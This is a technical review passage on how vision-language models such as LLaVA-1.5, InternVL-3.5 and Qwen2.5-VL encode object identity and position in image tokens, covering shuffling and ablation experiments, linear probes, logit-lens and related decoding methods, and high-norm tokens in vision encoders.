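| Boxes | Whole image | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Naming | None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Naming | Within the object | 58.4 | 65.2 | 83.2 |
| Naming | Whole image | 62.4 | 67.0 | 81.2 |

Vision-language models can still name objects when every image token is in the wrong place. LLaVA-1.5 7B did this slightly better on scrambled images than on intact ones, and nobody has explained why. For naming, the language model seems to treat the image as an unordered collection of tokens, each of which already holds enough information to identify what it covers.

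Scrambling all of an image's tokens stops the model from drawing correct bounding boxes, which is expected if the language model reads coordinates from the tokens' positions in the sequence. The result also rules out the idea that each token's content gives its original place in the image, because the model could then have drawn the right boxes from scrambled tokens.

The bag-of-tokens result extends to some questions that should require positions. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that randomly permuting LLaVA-1.5 7B's visual tokens lowered its scores only slightly on four standard benchmarks, including CV-Bench, which has questions about spatial relations. The small drops probably reflect the benchmarks as much as the model. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of shuffle sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on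 a synthetic benchmark where a model can't infer spatial relations from typical arrangements, such as a lamp being above a table.

The three models respond differently to shuffling tokens within the object. LLaVA-1.5 lost nothing in its smaller version and 1.8 points in its larger one, while InternVL-3.5 lost 34.9 points, nearly half its score. The paper describes the loss as slight compared with a full shuffle and concludes that the arrangement of tokens inside the object is largely irrelevant to the box, which is true of LLaVA-1.5 but not of InternVL-3.5.

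One plausible reason is that InternVL's boxes are more precise to begin with. A token at the object's edge covers part of the object and part of the background, and its content may indicate where in that patch the object ends. InternVL's thumbnail has only 16 tokens per side, so boxes that simply followed its token grid would often miss the stricter thresholds. To reach 72.6 per cent, the model must get finer information from either the content of edge tokens or the high-resolution tiles. Shuffling moves edge tokens into the middle of the object and would scramble this information. LLaVA may use little of this information even before shuffling.

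The averaged score isn't enough to confirm this. InternVL would score 37.7 if nearly all its boxes stayed above an IoU of 0.5 and hardly any passed 0.7, but also if half its boxes were untouched and the other half were lost completely. These cases imply very different things about how the model draws a box, and the success rates at each threshold would distinguish them.

### The containerization reading

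Schaumlöffel and colleagues call their interpretation containerization. In this view, an object's tokens jointly mark out a region, and the model reports the region's outline. Copying the tokens outward enlarges the region, but shuffling them inside it doesn't change the outline.

For LLaVA-1.5, the enlarged objects, the harmless internal shuffle and the unimportant interior all fit this explanation well. For InternVL-3.5, the copying result fits but the internal shuffle doesn't. The data there support at most the claim that object tokens set the rough extent of the box, while something about their arrangement sets its exact edges.

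Even for LLaVA, the word "container" implies more than the experiments tested. A model could get the same results without grouping tokens, by finding the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost positions that hold dog-like content and printing those four numbers. Copying a single dog token into a far corner of the image could distinguish the two methods. A model that looks for extremes would stretch its box to the corner, while one that groups neighbouring tokens would ignore the copy. The published experiment can't distinguish them because all its copies touched the object.

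### Thumbnail against tiles

InternVL-3.5's thumbnail and high-resolution tiles were close to interchangeable for naming objects, but not for predicting bounding boxes. Removing the object's tokens from the tiles alone lowered the box score from 72.6 to 62.9, and removing them from the thumbnail alone lowered it by 36.4 points. Removing them from both lowered it by 61.4 points, a third more than the two separate losses combined, whereas for naming the joint loss was three times the sum.

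The thumbnail probably matters more because box coordinates refer to the whole image. It shows the whole image on one grid, so a token's row and column translate directly into coordinates. The high-resolution tiles show sharper edges, but to use them the model must also work out which part of the image each tile came from and convert the position.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also split the results by COCO's object-size categories. For large objects, removing the thumbnail tokens lowered the box score by 26.1 per cent, while removing the tile tokens raised it by 6.5 per cent. For small objects, the same removals lowered the score by 64.8 and 54.3 per cent respectively, so the model appears to need both views for small objects.

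The small-object figures deserve some caution. COCO counts an object as small if its area is below 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels, but the dataset excludes objects that fill less than 0.4 per cent of the image, which is 1,229 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. If the sizes refer to the original photographs, as is usual with COCO, only images under 256,000 pixels can contribute a small object, so these objects must be a small and unusual part of the 2,248.

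### Where a token's position becomes readable

If the language model takes coordinates from the sequence, its internal states should represent rows and columns at some depth. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. They trained separate probes to predict each token's row and column at the projector and at every layer of the encoder and the language model. They used 50,000 ImageNet images to train each probe and 10,000 to test it.

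In the encoders, position was easy to decode from early layers but had largely vanished by the last ones. In the language model, the probes did poorly at first and improved quickly with depth. In the main text, their performance peaks at layer 12 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, layer 13 for LLaVA-1.5 13B and layer 7 for InternVL-3.5. The supplement swaps the two LLaVA values. Liu and colleagues trained similar probes in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* and found peaks near layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, layer 12 for the 13B version and layer 10 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

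The start is low because these language models encode position by rotating queries and keys in attention, as Qwen2.5-VL's encoder does, and add no position vector to the tokens. At the input, a probe can therefore find a visual token's position in its vector only if the encoder left that information there. After a few layers, attention may have added position information to the vectors.

The model still has to turn a slot number into a row and a column by dividing by the width of the grid. In LLaVA's grid, for example, slot 250 is row 10, column 10. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the projector's output keeps a strong position signal at the four corners of the image, and they propose that the language model uses the corners as anchors to work out where each row ends.

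The paper did not test the idea that corner tokens act as anchors by removing those tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has also only seen 24-by-24 grids, so it could have learned the width in training and need no anchors. The causal mask is a further limit, because a token in the middle of the image can attend to the two top corners but not to the two bottom ones. The top right corner would have to be the main anchor, since it marks the end of the first row and so indicates the width.

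A probe can show that position information is present, but not that the model uses it. The shuffling test showed that the model does use it, since scrambling the token sequence at the input made the bounding boxes useless.

### Judging left and right without the target

Liu and colleagues asked whether a model needs to locate two objects precisely to say how they are arranged. They took their images from What's Up, a benchmark of photographs showing the same objects in different arrangements, introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023). Because a mug appears on every side of the same plate, the usual position of mugs doesn't help a model answer.

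The researchers kept 614 images. In 206 of them, an object stands to the left or right of a table, chair or armchair. In the other 408, two household objects stand side by side or one in front of the other. For each image, the model gave a box for the target (the object the question is about), a box for the reference (the object the target is compared with), and an answer to a multiple-choice question with four possible relations. They then mean-ablated the tokens of one object at a time.

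The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, in per cent, are the important ones:

| Tokens replaced | Target box score | Reference box score | Relation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target, shrunk by one token | 84.6 | 86.8 | 95.9 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and one-token buffer | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Random, as many as target and buffer | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
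| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and one-token buffer | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random, as many as reference and buffer | 83.6 | 83.9 | 95.1 |

Without the target's tokens, Qwen lost 65 points on the target's box but 1.3 points on the relation, about 8 of 614 images. Liu and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning depends on the coarse layout around the objects and doesn't require precise localization. Their evidence for the role of layout is the larger loss with a buffer, 6.4 points for the target's tokens against 1.6 for random tokens.

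According to the paper's introduction, removing evidence from the object's interior sharply degrades coordinate recovery. But in the table, removing only the interior (the shrunken-mask rows) left Qwen's target box score at its baseline of 84.6. It lowered LLaVA-1.5 13B's target score from 29.9 to 23.5, while removing the whole object lowered it to 2.0. The boxes depend on the object's tokens including those at its rim, as they did in the COCO experiments.

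### Only one model carries the result

Liu and colleagues report the same dissociation for the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but it means little there. Before any ablation, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 24.8 per cent of the relation questions correctly, and chance on these four-option questions is 25 per cent. Removing tokens cannot lower a score that is already at chance, so a stable relation score in this model does not show what the relation depends on. The 13B version started at 40.2 per cent, so its score could fall only about 15 points before reaching chance.

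LLaVA-1.5 7B can tell left from right better than the poor score suggests. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested it on What's Up images with questions about one axis at a time, such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. It answered 85 per cent correctly, where guessing gives 50. When the target and reference were swapped, it got both versions of the question right 75 per cent of the time. Ablating tokens under this easier prompt would make drops in accuracy measurable in the LLaVA rows.

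For now the claim rests on one model with a baseline close to the ceiling.

### What else could keep the answer right

Qwen's relation accuracy might persist without the target's tokens for several reasons, and only some of them suggest that the model relies on coarse layout.

The least interesting explanation is that the block of average tokens shows the model where the object was. If the question mentions a mug and a plate and only the plate is visible, the model could infer that the mug was in the blank area beside it. The box scores put some limit on this explanation. The target and its buffer together cover about 6.7 per cent of the tokens, against 4.2 for the target alone, so a box drawn around the whole blank would overlap the true box with an IoU of very roughly 0.6. That would pass the lowest threshold and yield a score near 33. Qwen scored 2.6, so it doesn't draw boxes around blanks.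 But a relation requires far less precision than a box, and the model could still use the blank as a rough guide to the object's position.

Another result from Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they used attention knockout to stop the text positions from attending to the object's tokens in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 13B's relation accuracy fell towards chance. Unlike knockout, replacing the tokens with averages leaves their positions open to attention, and later layers can partly refill them from neighbouring tokens.

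The model could also infer the answer from the remaining object. In the photographs with furniture, the table or chair usually stands near the middle and the smaller object to one side. Even without the table's tokens, the smaller object's position in the frame indicates which side it is on. This would explain why removing the reference did even less harm than removing the target, though the difference is only about six images.

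Ablating both objects at once would test this, but Liu and colleagues didn't do it. They could test the other explanation by removing the target's tokens and putting an equal-sized block of average tokens on the opposite side of the reference. If the model's answer changed to match the position of that block, it would be based on the blank created by the ablation.

### One object's vector can encode the other's side

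There is a more interesting reason why one object might be enough. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, worked out what the encoder's rotary position code does to two objects, A and B, each simplified to a single patch. When A's patch attends to B's, the strength of the connection depends on a product $z = q_A k_B^{*}$ of two complex numbers, one from each patch, and on the horizontal offset of $m$ columns between them. With $\theta$ the rotation per column, the horizontal part of the score is

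$$\text{Re}\left[z\,e^{\mp i m\theta}\right] = \text{Re}(z)\cos(m\theta) \pm \text{Im}(z)\sin(m\theta)$$

where the upper signs apply if A is to the left of B and the lower signs if it is to the right. The cosine term is the same on both sides. The sine term changes sign, so the amount of B that attention mixes into A's vector depends on which side B is on. A's tokens then hold information about the relation even if B's tokens later disappear.

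The derivation omits the normalising step that turns scores into attention weights, and the real encoder has many layers and patches. Li and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-VL 7B by overwriting one object's tokens with the other's in the second group of What's Up photographs. The average probability of the right answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. They take this as evidence that one object's tokens contain enough to determine the relation. But this test has the same weakness as the ablation, because the overwritten positions still hold object-like tokens, so the model can detect that something is there.

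### Layout information in the background

The relation may also survive because tokens outside the two objects carry it. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, trained linear probes on the visual tokens of three objects in a row to predict whether each object was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The probes also assigned these labels to the background, in vertical strips above and below each object. A probe that has to pick one of 24 columns recovers little at the language model's input, but a probe that only has to distinguish left, middle and right recovers plenty, even from blank background. This coarser position is enough for a spatial relation but not for a bounding box.

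The researchers also tested whether the model uses this signal. In images of three coloured squares, they swapped the order information of the left and right squares while keeping the colours the same, by copying in tokens from a second image where those two colours had switched sides. Copying only the tokens over the squares didn't reliably change Qwen2-VL 7B's answer. When they also copied the background strips, the answer switched to the square on the other side. The strips are four tokens wide and run the length of the image, so they are much larger than the squares, and part of the difference could come from the size of the change. Still, the result is hard to explain if the relation is stored in the objects' own tokens.

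Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. They paired synthetic images in which two objects had swapped places, and copied states from the first image's run into the second's. Copying all the visual tokens almost fully restored the first image's answer. Copying only the tokens inside the two objects' boxes worked less well, even though this put each object's tokens back where the first image had them. Copying the rows or columns of tokens that pass through the objects gave results between these two.

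The size of the gap varies by model. In the reverse experiment, they copied states from the swapped image into the original run. Averaged over layers, copying the states of all the visual tokens flipped 63 per cent of the answers in LLaVA-1.6, 69 per cent in InternVL-3.5 and 51 per cent in Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model. Copying only those of the objects and their strips flipped 34, 12 and 5 per cent, respectively.

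Boxes and relations may get position information from different parts of the network. Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the horizontal position code in the image encoder without changing the pixels, so that each patch had the column number it would have in a flipped photograph. Three models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Qwen3-VL 4B and InternVL3 2B, then gave the answer they would give for the flipped image on 84 to 93 per cent of CV-Bench's left–right questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so disruption alone accounts for some of these changes, and shifting the code by half the grid also flipped most answers. But random rearrangements of the code flipped answers more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points.

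Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model, by contrast, changed at most 2.8 per cent of the left–right answers that the models got right on both the original and the flipped image. Reordering the visual tokens made no more difference than a control change along the other axis. InternVL-3.5's box score, however, fell from 72.6 to 4.7 when Schaumlöffel and colleagues scrambled the token order. The two studies used different models and changed the order in different ways, and mirroring the position numbers is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL because it barely alters the rotation angles. If the same difference appears within a single model, its left–right answers depend mostly on what the encoder put into the tokens, while its box coordinates depend mostly on where those tokens sit in the language model's sequence.

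## Reading what individual image tokens encode

Decoding methods translate an image token's vector into words to show what that token contains, whereas removing or shuffling tokens shows only how much an answer depends on them. If the tokens over a dog decode to "dog" and those over the sofa beside it don't, information about the dog can be read from the tokens at its location.

### The logit lens on an image patch

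A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each entry in its vocabulary. Multiplying the last vector by this matrix gives every entry a score, and the scores determine the next word-piece. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. For the visual token at position $i$ after layer $l$, it returns

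$$\hat{w}_i^l = \arg\max_{v}\; \left[W_U h_i^l\right]_v$$

which is the vocabulary entry $v$ whose row has the largest dot product with the token's vector. In LLaVA-1.5, a token over a dog's ear has 33 such readings, one at the input and one after each of the 32 layers.

Neo and colleagues found that visual tokens in the later layers often decode to words for what their patches show. There was no strong reason to expect this, because LLaVA's training corrects the model only on the text of its answers and doesn't directly teach it to predict words at image positions.

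To measure this, they took 170 COCO photographs, each with an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels, much larger than the objects in their ablation tests. For each photograph, they found the layer where the largest share of the object's tokens decoded to the name of its class. On average, that share was 23.7 per cent and the layer was 25.7 out of 33. Choosing the best layer separately for each image somewhat inflates the average share, because no single layer used for every image could have exceeded it.

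The share was only 6.5 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B, on 253 images, with the best layer at 25.1 out of 29. Neo and colleagues describe this as a share of "the visual tokens", while the LLaVA figure is a share of the object's tokens. They say they used the same method, so the wording is probably imprecise. If it is literal, the result is very different, because an object of that size fills 6.5 to 9.8 per cent of a 640 by 480 photograph, and 6.5 per cent of all visual tokens would be most of the object's tokens.

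### Why a low share can hide a lot

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, so 23.7 per cent is far above chance. It is lower than one would expect if the object's tokens hold its identity, in large part because the scoring rule accepts only one word per object.

Many misses still describe the image well. In one of Neo and colleagues' examples, tokens over a sweater decode to "swe", the first piece of the word, and others decode to "diam" and "cross", which fit the knitted pattern. Tokens over a child's face decode to "look" and "gaz" (presumably the start of "gaze"). Some tokens over a switch decode to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. COCO has no class for sweaters, and some of its class names, such as "traffic light", take more than one vocabulary entry, so the top entry alone can't match them in full.

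The logit lens also discards everything below first place. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, recorded where the right word ranked instead. They used LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with about 7 billion parameters, and 6,074 photographs in which people had marked objects and their attributes. For visual token $k$ at layer $l$, the score is

$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{rank}_l(k,u) > r_l(k)\right]$$

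where $r_l(k)$ is the best rank of any spelling of the right word and $T^-$ is a set of competing words. The score is the fraction of competitors that rank below the right word. When the right word is the object's name, the competitors are the rest of the vocabulary.

Veikherman and colleagues took the median score of the tokens inside each object's marked region and of those outside it. They then trained a small classifier on the scores from every layer to tell the two regions apart. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random inside region above a random outside one, was 0.90 for LLaVA and 0.81 for Qwen, where guessing gives 0.5. A rival method, which used the highest probability of the object's name at any token, reached only 0.53 and 0.58. That method is at a disadvantage because the background usually has more tokens and so more chances of a high maximum. Even so, the gap suggests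 that the object's name scores relatively high at a typical token over the object without ranking first. The median scores also allow a comparison with tokens away from the object, which the 23.7 per cent figure lacks.

### Comparing tokens with words at the input

A word that appears at layer 25 could have come from the image encoder, or the language model could have added it along the way. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, wanted to separate these cases. Their method, EmbedLens, compares a visual token $h$ with the vectors $e_w$ that the language model looks up for each word $w$ before its first layer:

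$$\text{EmbedLens}(h) = \text{top-}5_{w}\; \frac{h^{\top} e_w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_w\rVert}$$

If an image token matches "dog" at the language model's input, the match must come from the encoder and projector, because the language model has not yet processed the token.

On COCO images, Fan and colleagues counted an object's label as found if it was among the five closest words for any visual token in the image. By this measure, EmbedLens found more labels than the logit lens in the shallow and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The measure is lenient because LLaVA has 576 visual tokens with five words each, so a label has 2,880 chances to match.

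By a stricter count, only about 2 per cent of the tokens inside an object's bounding box returned its label at the input, rising to about 10 per cent after the seventh layer. Boxes include some background, which lowers both figures. Object words are present before the language model processes the tokens, but only in a few of them, which fits the "_status" strings that Kim and colleagues found at the input.

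Fan and colleagues conclude that few tokens carry meaningful object information. They sort visual tokens into sink, dead and alive groups, and attribute all image-specific content to the alive group, which makes up about 60 per cent of the tokens. But a token that doesn't return the label may still hold the object's identity in a form that this comparison misses. The ranking results suggest this, as does Schaumlöffel and colleagues' finding that models could usually name an object without its interior tokens.

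### An object packed into one patch

Fan and colleagues also tested how much a model can get from a single image patch. They drew 70 images in which one object or a short piece of text fits inside a patch, then asked the model what it was, what colour it was and how many there were. Thirty of the images contain objects, 20 contain text on a plain background, and 20 contain text on a coloured background.

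The model named six of the objects correctly, and for five of those it also got the colour and number right. It read "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack" from one patch, but it often failed on strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the language model's vocabulary splits into separate pieces. The researchers write that a single token "routinely" bundles several attributes. Six recognised objects are weak evidence for "routinely", though they show that it can happen.

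The test fits the object into one patch of pixels, but the encoder may still have copied information about the bus or the word into neighbouring tokens. Replacing every token except the one over the object would show whether that token was enough.

When asked about the colour of an object that differed from its surroundings, the model tended to report the surrounding colour. In one image, the token over the digit 9 did not decode to anything related to green at any layer, yet the model answered that the digit was green. It gave the same answer after the researchers recoloured the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the background. In this case the answer came from tokens outside the object, so reading the object's own token would not have predicted it.

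### Comparing tokens with words in context

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that the input and output vocabularies are both the wrong reference for interpreting image tokens. As a word passes through a language model, its vector comes to reflect the surrounding phrase, so the vector for "stories" in "building with many stories" ends up far from the word's vocabulary entry. LatentLens uses these contextual vectors as its reference instead.

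The researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with captions for individual regions, through each language model. They stored up to 20 vectors for each vocabulary entry at each of eight layers. To decode a visual token, they found the five stored vectors, from any of those layers, with the highest cosine similarity to it and returned the matching words with the phrases they came from. For example, a patch of a church tower returned "clocks" from the phrase "large tower with clocks".

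GPT-5 judged whether each token was interpretable, using the image with a red box around the token and its eight neighbours, and the five returned words without their phrases. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was loosely related to its contents, or named something elsewhere in the image. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68.

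| Method | Compares the visual token with | Returns | Tokens judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Rows of the output matrix | Word-pieces | 24 |
| Input embeddings (the EmbedLens comparison) | Word vectors before the first layer | Word-pieces | 32 |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words in phrases, from eight layers | Words with their phrases | 68 |

These are averages over 15 models and all the layers tested. The paper also reports figures of about 72 per cent, but they cover smaller sets, such as one pairing of the OLMo language model with CLIP. Among individual models, Molmo-7B-D scored 86 per cent, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B scored between 55 and 62, and two models of 32 and 34 billion parameters scored 33 to 35.

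The judging rule is a bigger problem than the spread for the question of locality. A token over a blank wall that returns "dog" counts as interpretable if there is a dog elsewhere in the picture. The 68 per cent is therefore the share of tokens that yield a word somehow related to the picture, which is a much weaker finding than that tokens describe their own patches.

LatentLens also draws its words from descriptions of photographs. A word picked at random from these descriptions might be "wall", "white" or "sky", which fit many pictures, while a random token from the full vocabulary is often a word fragment or punctuation. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may influence the judgments. Running the judge on words decoded from a different photograph would show how much of the gap between methods comes from the corpus.

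What a token decodes to also depends on the model's training task. The researchers built nine of the 15 models themselves, using image captions to train a projector between a fixed encoder and a fixed language model. When they trained the OLMo and CLIP pair on a spatial task instead, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 points from 72.3%, and none of the closest matches stayed the same. Tokens may be easy to read as words partly because training rewarded the model for describing pictures.

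### Why the methods disagree about early layers

The logit lens finds little in early layers, while LatentLens finds interpretable tokens from the input onwards, mainly because the two methods use different reference vectors. The logit lens uses the output matrix, which suits vectors that are about to become a prediction rather than vectors in early layers.

Input word vectors are also a poor match for visual tokens in early layers. Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the vectors of words in context, taken from different layers of the language model. With OLMo and the SigLIP image encoder, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, whatever layer the visual token was in. A visual token seems to enter the language model already resembling a word that has been through several layers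 of processing.

Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Because visual tokens have such long vectors, each early layer's update barely changes their direction. For example, an update of length 5 turns a vector of length 100 by less than three degrees. They also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which visual tokens skip the early layers and join at layer 4, 5 or 6. These versions had average scores of 53.2, 53.3 and 52.9, respectively, compared with 52.7 for the original.

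Neo and colleagues describe the rise in the logit lens results with depth as the model refining visual tokens towards words. Some refinement probably happens, since the EmbedLens label count also grows over the first seven layers. But part of the rise may occur only because the output matrix becomes a better reference for the vectors as they near the output.

Scoring rules also explain some of the disagreement. In the same comparison with input embeddings, Fan and colleagues required the object's exact label inside its box and got about 2 per cent. Krojer and colleagues accepted any related word and got 34 to 62 per cent for models built on OLMo and under 20 per cent for those built on Qwen2. Even with the logit lens, Veikherman and colleagues found strong evidence of the right material in Qwen2.5-VL's early layers by ranking it only against other materials. Colour and object names became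 clear only near the final layer.

### Words that don't describe the patch

Neo and colleagues also found tokens that decoded to words that didn't match their position in the image. In a photograph of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing these tokens with the average token didn't change the model's description of the image, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions.

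The replacement had removed whatever the encoder put there, so the language model must have produced the numbers itself, perhaps by drawing on visual tokens earlier in the sequence. The example shows that a decoded word can arise after the encoder has finished and that the description didn't need it. This case study covers a few tokens, and nobody has measured how common the effect is.

Other tokens lose their visual words in the last layers. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, decoded patches at layers 26 to 28 and got commas, "a", "in", "by" and "and". They attribute this to a bias towards common patterns of text, which they locate in a few directions that account for most of the variation among caption vectors. With $m$ the average caption vector and $k_1, \dots, k_K$ those directions, they subtract the bias from a visual token $v$:

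$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left((v - m)\cdot k_j\right) k_j$$

After this step, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator".

The published evidence consists of 11 patches from four images, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. One patch decoded to a control marker from Qwen's vocabulary, so the examples probably come from Qwen2.5-VL, where layers 26 to 28 are the last three. Those layers prepare the prediction of the next word, and "a" or a comma is a likely next word almost anywhere. Krojer and colleagues saw something similar with text inside images, where the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word, for a patch that LatentLens decoded as "couch".

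The title's claim that language overwrites vision seems too strong. Subtracting a few directions can't create the word "refrigerator", so the visual content must still have been present but ranked below function words. The same effect might explain some of Qwen2-VL-2B's low share in Neo and colleagues' test, where the best layers were also near the end.

Removing the directions reduced the share of objects mentioned in the models' captions that were not in the picture, from 10.4 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.8 to 13.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. But LLaVA-1.5 also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (75.1 per cent, down from 77.9), so part of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall.

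### Encoded but not used

Decoding shows what a token contains, but not whether the model uses that information to answer. The numbers over the apples could be read but made no difference to the answer, and the colour of the digit 9 came from somewhere else. Krojer and colleagues say they didn't study whether the words LatentLens returns affect what a model does.

Veikherman and colleagues measured this gap. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL to choose the colour, material or shape of an object from a list of options. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether its internal states contained evidence for both the object and the correct attribute. For attributes, they used the ranking score from the object's own tokens, with the other values in the category as competitors. This score distinguished present from absent attributes with an AUC of 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for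 shape in LLaVA, and 0.94 for colour and material and 0.87 for shape in Qwen. Shape was probably harder because a patch from the middle of a table can show that the table is red and wooden but not that it is round.

They found that the evidence was encoded in 84.4 per cent of the cases LLaVA got wrong and 70.0 per cent of those Qwen got wrong, and concluded that these models fail to use evidence they have encoded more often than they fail to encode it.

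Since the detector makes mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to each object, which should weaken the evidence, and ran the detector again. Let $q$ be the share of errors with no detected evidence in the original images, and $q_-$ the share in the noisy ones. The true share of errors with encoded evidence is then at least

$$1 - \frac{q}{q_-}$$

For LLaVA, $q$ is 15.6 per cent, and the published bound of 77.5 per cent implies that $q_-$ is about 69 per cent. If the detector finds nothing in at least 69 per cent of the cases where evidence is truly missing, such cases make up at most 15.6 / 0.69, or about 22.5 per cent, of the errors. The published bound for Qwen is 61.0 per cent.

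The bound depends on that "at least", which may not hold. Suppose the encoder recognises a stop sign but doesn't register its colour. "Red" may still rank high because it is associated with stop signs. Noise over the sign would hide both the object's identity and its colour, so the detector would more often find nothing in the noisy image than in the original, and the bound would be too high.

The detector can also report the right colour when a wrong one ranks above it. With 11 colours in four spellings each, a colour in second place still outranks 36 of its 40 competitors and scores 0.9. Running the detector on the model's wrong answer too would show how often it detects both colours. In those cases the evidence was ambiguous, and the model didn't simply ignore it. Some errors may also be disagreements over labels, because the researchers merged the dataset's finer categories, counting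 cream as white and diamond-shaped as triangular.

They also intervened on the model, multiplying the attention weight from text positions to the object's tokens by about 7.4 at every layer before renormalising. This made fewer than 5 per cent of the right answers wrong. It corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where they had detected evidence and 12 per cent of the others, which suggests that the model can sometimes use the decoded content. However, the errors with detected evidence may already have been closer to correct, so that any push towards the object would fix more of them, and about three quarters of them stayed wrong.

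## High-norm tokens in the image encoder

The idea that a few unusual tokens summarise the whole image comes from research on image encoders with no language model attached. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that isolated spikes over empty background in the attention maps of several encoders came from high-norm tokens. Most of their measurements come from DINOv2-g, the largest version of an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels or captions.

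### Where they appear

Most patch tokens at the output of DINOv2-g have a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37 per cent have a norm above 150, with few in between. These high-norm tokens are roughly ten times the usual length. At the same rate, LLaVA-1.5's 576 patch tokens would include about 14 of them, though the rate differs between encoders.

The difference in length emerges around layer 15 of DINOv2-g's 40 layers. It appears only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer, when attention had not yet mixed them, and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were unusually similar to their neighbours, as patches of plain background are. They concluded that the encoder reuses these positions to store information about the whole image,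 because overwriting a patch that resembles its neighbours loses little information.

High-norm tokens were also more common near the image border, where photographs tend to show background. LLaVA-1.5 pads photographs to a square before encoding them, which adds a wide uniform border where such tokens seem likely to appear. Darcet and colleagues didn't test padded images.

### Probing for local and global content

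To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers froze the encoder and trained linear probes on single tokens.

One linear probe predicted each token's position in the grid. It was correct for 41.7 per cent of ordinary tokens, with an average error of 0.79 grid steps, and for 22.8 per cent of high-norm tokens, with an average error of 5.09. Another reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens therefore retain less information about their own patch, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

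To test for global content, the researchers picked one token at random from each image and trained a probe to classify the image from that token. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. The class token is an extra token that the encoder uses to summarise the image.

| Images | Class token | One high-norm token | One ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
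| Places (scenes) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Cars (models of car) | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| Aircraft (models of aircraft) | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| CUB (species of bird) | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |

High-norm tokens have a very large advantage over ordinary patches in classifying closely related categories, but only a small one for broad categories. To tell two car models apart, a classifier probably needs evidence from several parts of the car, and one ordinary patch rarely contains enough.

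In 65.8 per cent of cases on ImageNet, one ordinary token picked at random is enough to identify the image's category out of 1,000. Many ImageNet photographs show one large object, so a random patch often lies on it, but attention may also have spread information about the object to background tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record whether the chosen patch was on the object.

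As with the position probes, success here doesn't show that a later model uses the information. A language model could identify the car from several ordinary tokens together, so showing that its answer depends on a high-norm token would require intervening on the language model.

### Other encoders and smaller models

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probes on more encoders, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DeiT3, which was trained on labelled images. They defined high-norm tokens as the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so every model has some, whether or not they form a separate group. The table shows each probe's accuracy as a percentage.

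| Encoder | Position, ordinary | Position, high-norm | ImageNet class, ordinary | ImageNet class, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
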